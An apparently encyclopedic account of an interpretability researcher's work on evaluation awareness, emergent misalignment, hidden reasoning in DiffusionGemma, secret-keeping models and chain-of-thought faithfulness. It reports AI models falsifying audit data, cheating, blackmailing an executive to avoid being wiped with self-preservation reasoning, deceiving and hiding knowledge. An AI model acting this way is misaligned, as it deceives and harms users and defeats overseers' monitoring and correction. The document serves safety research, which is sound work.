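In December 2025 the team explained its new approach in two posts, both of which Rajamanoharan co-wrote. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* covers how to choose and run projects, while *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* covers which problems to choose. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

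The team had given up on an almost complete reverse-engineering of networks. That goal still looked far away, while partial understanding was already useful. The team now starts with a safety problem and uses whatever method measurably helps, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought. One of its examples was the shutdown study, where reading the reasoning and rewording the instructions had been enough.

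Researchers measure progress on a proxy task, which stands in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models. Success on a good proxy task should convince them that they are closer to that goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a poor proxy task and still miss real deception.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better here than simpler ways of finding the direction.

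The team applied the same standard to its own SAE work and said it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by using fidelity and sparsity to measure progress.

In the companion post, Google DeepMind's team proposed using interpretability to determine whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. It also recommended probes as monitors for bad behaviour that need little compute. The team chose goals that don't require complete explanations because it considered interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but rarely complete or precise.

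Critics worried that this approach would discourage the work most likely to produce a breakthrough. One commenter argued that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be used, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts the team's position with that of Leo Gao, who defends the goal of fully understanding networks from the bottom up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by another critic, argues that researchers who have a score to improve will neglect understanding, so a tool may do well on a benchmark while giving false explanations of a model's reasoning.

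The team acknowledged that undirected research might produce the most important insights and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. It wanted some researchers to continue this work, but thought curiosity had already drawn too many people in the field to it. The disagreement depends largely on whether partial understanding is useful. If it is, proxy tasks should show gains as understanding improves. If most of the benefit comes only once understanding is nearly complete, proxy tasks could lead researchers to abandon a good approach too early.

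### Evaluation awareness

In June 2026 Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported that recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Their post, *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, was the first in a series of research updates from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and so look safer than it is.

They studied Gemini 3.1 Pro in three public test environments:

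- **ODCV-Bench** has 40 scenarios in which finishing a task conflicts with ethics. In one, a clinic's records must be complete before an audit, but some data are missing. The researchers collected 400 runs.
- **Secret Number** asks the model to find a number between 1 and 1,024 using hints that are wrong 30% of the time. The model can cheat by opening the file that contains the answer, although the prompt forbids cheating. There were 60 runs.
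- **Agentic Misalignment** casts the model as a company's AI system. It learns from emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. There were 100 runs.

Another Gemini model judged whether each run was ethical and whether the reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial. In runs where the reasoning clearly did, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. The type of artificial situation mattered more. Gemini behaved better when it reasoned that the scenario was a safety test or a trap, and worse when it reasoned that it was a puzzle or a role-play. In one run it called the scenario a "classic AI ethics test" but still falsified the data, writing "this is an incredibly clever puzzle!"

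A model may therefore misbehave either more or less in a test than in real use. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not treat the puzzle explanation as an excuse, because real work can also look like a puzzle.

The runs show a correlation, and the model's stated reasons may not have caused its actions. One author commented that telling Gemini it was in an alignment test could easily eliminate the unethical behaviour in these environments. That is better evidence of cause, though the post gives no figures for it. The team chose these environments because Gemini did strikingly badly in them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved well, so the results don't show how often Gemini misbehaves in general.

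### DiffusionGemma

Reading a model's reasoning was central to both the shutdown and evaluation studies, but future models may do more of their reasoning in numbers that people can't read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examined an early case. Rajamanoharan co-authored the paper and helped discover some of the original results.

Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions, it passes on its current tokens and vectors that can carry information about several alternatives at once. If those vectors are unreadable, the longest chain of hidden computation could be up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

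Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needed all that information. At each position they kept only the tokens the model gave a probability above 3%, and removed the detail about the rest. Performance on maths, science and coding tests did not fall. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text or at nearby words. If people can read these intermediate guesses, the hidden chain is only 1.1 times as long as Gemma 4's.

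Rajamanoharan helped find two unusual behaviours. One is "token smearing", in which the model predicts a word at several neighbouring positions before settling on where it belongs. When writing code about balanced brackets, for example, it first predicted "bracket" at positions across much of a comment.

The other, "intermediate-context reasoning", is more important for safety. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone reading the finished answer would not see a step the model had relied on.

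In standard tests, monitors could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's written output as from Gemma 4's. Those tests used long answers made of many blocks, which the model writes in order, so the results may not reflect reasoning hidden within a single block. Engels and colleagues also cautioned that later diffusion models with larger blocks or different training could be harder to monitor.

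No public notice of a change in Rajamanoharan's role has turned up for the second half of 2026.

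## Supervising research fellows, 2024 to 2026

While the team was changing direction, Rajamanoharan advised junior researchers, many of them fellows in Nanda's part of the MATS programme. They worked on several of the team's questions, including what SAEs are good for and why models misbehave.

### Nanda's stream at MATS

Nanda selects the fellows in his group, or stream, mainly by watching them do research. Applicants for MATS 9.0, the round that ended in March 2026, spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent in a write-up. Nanda planned to admit about 32 of them to a five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He would then choose about eight, based largely on their work in the sprint, to spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, California.

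In Berkeley each pair works on a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. The fellows write the code and run the experiments. Nanda helps them choose a problem, abandon dead ends and design experiments that can settle a question. The fellows usually publish the paper at a leading machine learning conference as joint first authors. MATS says Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows.

MATS lists Nanda as the stream's only mentor, so the evidence of Rajamanoharan's role comes from papers and posts. The earliest MATS paper found with Rajamanoharan as a co-author is *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, published in November 2024.

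Later contribution statements are more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which MATS supported, credits Rajamanoharan with advice, feedback and contributions to the writing. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) names Rajamanoharan as one of four advisers but identifies Conmy and Marks as the main ones. Rajamanoharan's clearest technical contribution is to *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which lists it as proposing one of the paper's methods. Nanda was the main supervisor of that project.

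Several MATS 9.0 posts list Nanda and Rajamanoharan together as the work's supervisors or advisers. This suggests a larger role than in 2025, when Rajamanoharan was usually one of several advisers.

### Emergent misalignment

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked with Edward Turner and Anna Soligo on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported the effect earlier in 2025 in models they fine-tuned to write insecure code. Turner, Soligo and their colleagues published two follow-up papers that June.

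Insecure code was poorly suited to further research. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues saw the effect in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families only in versions specialised for coding. The group therefore wanted better model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw in order to study it.

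Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) described how they made their datasets in a November talk. It has the same title as their ICLR 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. For each subject, such as medicine, GPT-4o listed subtopics and wrote harmless questions about them, then answered each question twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error. The researchers fine-tuned models on the wrong answers and kept the correct ones for a baseline. Other datasets covered extreme sports and risky financial advice.

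They often trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a model's weight matrix W₀ and learn a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + AB

A is tall and thin, and B is short and wide. If W₀ is 5,120 by 5,120, it holds about 26 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has only 10,240. An adapter this small is easier to study than a fully retrained model.

To measure misalignment, the researchers collected 400 answers to eight open-ended questions from each training run. A language model scored every answer for alignment and for coherence. The coherence score matters because fine-tuning can damage a model, and garbled text would be weak evidence of its values. Every model they tested, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned while remaining coherent. One answer advised doctors to perform unnecessary surgery for extra money, and another called AI superior because of its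 rationality.

The questions sometimes fall within the training subject. One asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice may answer by simply repeating what it learned in training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* removes such answers before counting. Without that step, the score for a finance-trained model may overstate how far the misalignment has spread.

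Soligo and colleagues then looked for the cause in the residual stream. They averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. The result was a single direction, a list of 5,120 numbers in a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding it to the activations of a normal model produced misaligned answers. To remove it from a misaligned model, they subtracted the part of each activation vector x that lay along it:

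x′ = x − (v · x)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1. This made the model behave well again.

Removing the same direction also re-aligned models they had fine-tuned on different datasets. Directions taken from separate models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity alone would be weak evidence, because two misaligned models may have similar activations just from writing similar text. The removal test is stronger evidence because it changed how the models behaved.

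### Why models learn the general version

None of this explains why training a model on bad medical advice makes it behave badly in general. Experts failed to predict the original result in a survey registered beforehand. Soligo and Turner, as joint first authors, addressed this question in a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, which became part of the ICLR paper.

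They began by trying to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice the model still became broadly misaligned, and with less than that it barely learned to give bad medical advice at all. They succeeded by adding a penalty:

loss = error on the bad medical answers + λ · KL divergence on other subjects

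KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the fine-tuned model's next-word predictions with the original model's, so the penalty discourages any change outside medicine.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 40% | About 60% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | 0% | Under 5% |
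| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | 0% | Up to 65% |

A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. To see why, the researchers compared narrow and general versions of three small modifications to the same layer: a single added direction, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

They first scaled each modification up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller size. They then added noise while keeping the size of the modification fixed, and the narrow version's performance worsened faster. Finally, they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, and the model drifted back to general misalignment.

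A generally misaligned model does better on purely medical data than a narrowly misaligned one. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because a narrow model has to identify whether each question is medical before giving bad advice, and training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it.

Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average loss is 0.11. A narrow model gives the bad answer 0.95 on most questions, but only 0.01 on the one in twenty that it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28. The researcher offered this as a possible mechanism and had not yet tested it.

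A commenter pointed out that the comparison of losses is less surprising because the researchers had trained the narrow model with an extra penalty that was not meant to improve its medical score. The drift back after they removed the penalty is better evidence, since both versions then had the same training objective. Soligo and colleagues acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not used them to predict how a new model would generalise. They also left open why language models have such a broad concept of misalignment.

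### How the findings stand in 2026

Later research supports parts of this account but suggests the effect is less universal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, which is consistent with the claim that training favours the general solution.

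Other groups have had more trouble producing the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found consistent misalignment across training runs in only 2 of 12 open models. Those cases were concentrated among the largest models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and also found that susceptibility varied widely, but it found no clear relationship to size. Two models with similar overall scores could behave differently, and a low score could hide a large rise in one behaviour, such as deception.

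Some of the disagreement comes from the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) found that lengthening the evaluation prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it brittle, and suggested that superficial features of the training data might explain part of it. It also found limited evidence for a stable internal signature, because activations drifted back and forth during training whether a model was becoming more or less aligned.

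Adapter size may matter too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), low-rank adapters on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model strengthened an existing direction for misalignment. Higher-rank adapters did this less and learned the narrow task, writing insecure code, more precisely. One interpretation is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to build something new and has to reuse what is already in the model. Soligo and colleagues drew their main comparison from small adapters in one layer, so limited capacity could explain some of the advantage they found for the general solution, but they reported similar results with adapters in every layer.

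Other researchers have built on the finding of a shared direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces which attention heads contribute to that direction in different fine-tuned models.

### Hallucination and hidden knowledge

Two of the shorter projects came closer than the probing studies to using SAEs for discovery. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, the fellows Ferrando and Obeso studied why a model sometimes says it doesn't recognise a name and sometimes makes up facts about it. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that were active on one group but not the other.

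Ferrando and colleagues found latents that worked across all four kinds of entity. When they raised the "unknown" latent, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the "known" latent could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" latent also reduced later layers' attention to the name. This fits the circuit from *Fact Finding*, in which those layers carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt.

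The effects were weaker in the 9B model. The fellows also needed labelled examples to find the latents, so the study is only weak evidence that SAEs are good for discovery.

SAEs did less well in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, a project Bartosz Cywiński worked on during MATS. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret with help from various tools.

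The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. On direct questions, methods of this kind revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. SAEs also helped the guesser in most tests, but not as much. None of the tools worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

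In an earlier draft, internal tools had looked far better at finding the word. The researchers traced this to their training data, which was so narrow that the secret left an artificial mark on the model's activations. They corrected it by adding ten times as much ordinary chat data.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown study relied on reading a model's chain of thought. Two projects with fellows and outside researchers examined how far such reasoning can be trusted.

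Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions. For instance, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. It usually answered no to both. Its explanation for the first answer correctly compared the hemispheres, but its explanation for the second was that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to see both to notice the inconsistency.

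The share of the 4,834 pairs with this kind of unfaithful reasoning ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the figures fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions. The models are now old, but the problem persists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to find many more cases and gives examples from Qwen3-8B.

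*Thought Branches* examines whether a reason a model writes down affects what it does. Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan did the research and engineering as part of MATS. They used the blackmail scenario from Agentic Misalignment, in which models sometimes write things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". If that thought drives the blackmail, removing it should make blackmail less common.

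If the researchers delete the sentence only once, the model may write the same thing a few lines later, so Rajamanoharan proposed repeating the deletion. The researchers cut the reasoning at the sentence and let the model continue from there. If the idea returns, they cut again at that point, until it no longer appears. The number of cuts measures the idea's resilience. The researchers can then compare the model's decisions with the idea present and with it completely absent.

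Macar and colleagues applied this to four open reasoning models, using 20 blackmail runs from each and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four cuts, the fewest of any category, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Resampling only once, the simpler method, had shown little difference between categories, so Rajamanoharan's suggestion was important to the result.

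The finding agrees with the shutdown study, where an apparent survival drive also had a simpler explanation. But it doesn't rule out self-preservation, because the method tests only what a model writes, and the model could represent the same motive internally without mentioning it.

### Projects from MATS 9.0

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh, advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, extended this research in 2026. They worked on distinguishing scheming from confusion, which the DeepMind team had made a priority in December 2025.

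*Why Did My Model Do That?* tests hypotheses about a model's motive by changing the situation to see whether its behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. The paper found this the most effective way to check an explanation, but it recommends combining different methods because a single change can alter several things at once. In one case, it concluded that DeepSeek R1 had deceived to stay consistent with its own past, which was part of the constructed setup.

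Their companion post, *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, draws on more than 20 test environments. It warns that conflicting instructions or unintended hints can produce behaviour that looks interesting but reveals little about motives. *Model Incrimination*, an ICML 2026 paper on the same problem, provides six practice environments for researchers.

Another project tested how well models follow the documents that developers write to describe the models' intended values and behaviour. Arya Jakkli was the MATS fellow and first author. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. They then used an automated agent to press models to break these rules over long conversations, and searched separately for failures in single replies.

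Newer models did much better. On Anthropic's document, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to training on the documents, general improvements in training, or evaluation awareness.

Another MATS 9.0 project under Nanda and Rajamanoharan uses censored Chinese models, including Qwen3 32B, as model organisms. These could help with a weakness that Cywiński and colleagues acknowledged in their own experiment. They had given their models secrets in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model acquires its habits through a much longer process and may hide them in ways harder to detect.
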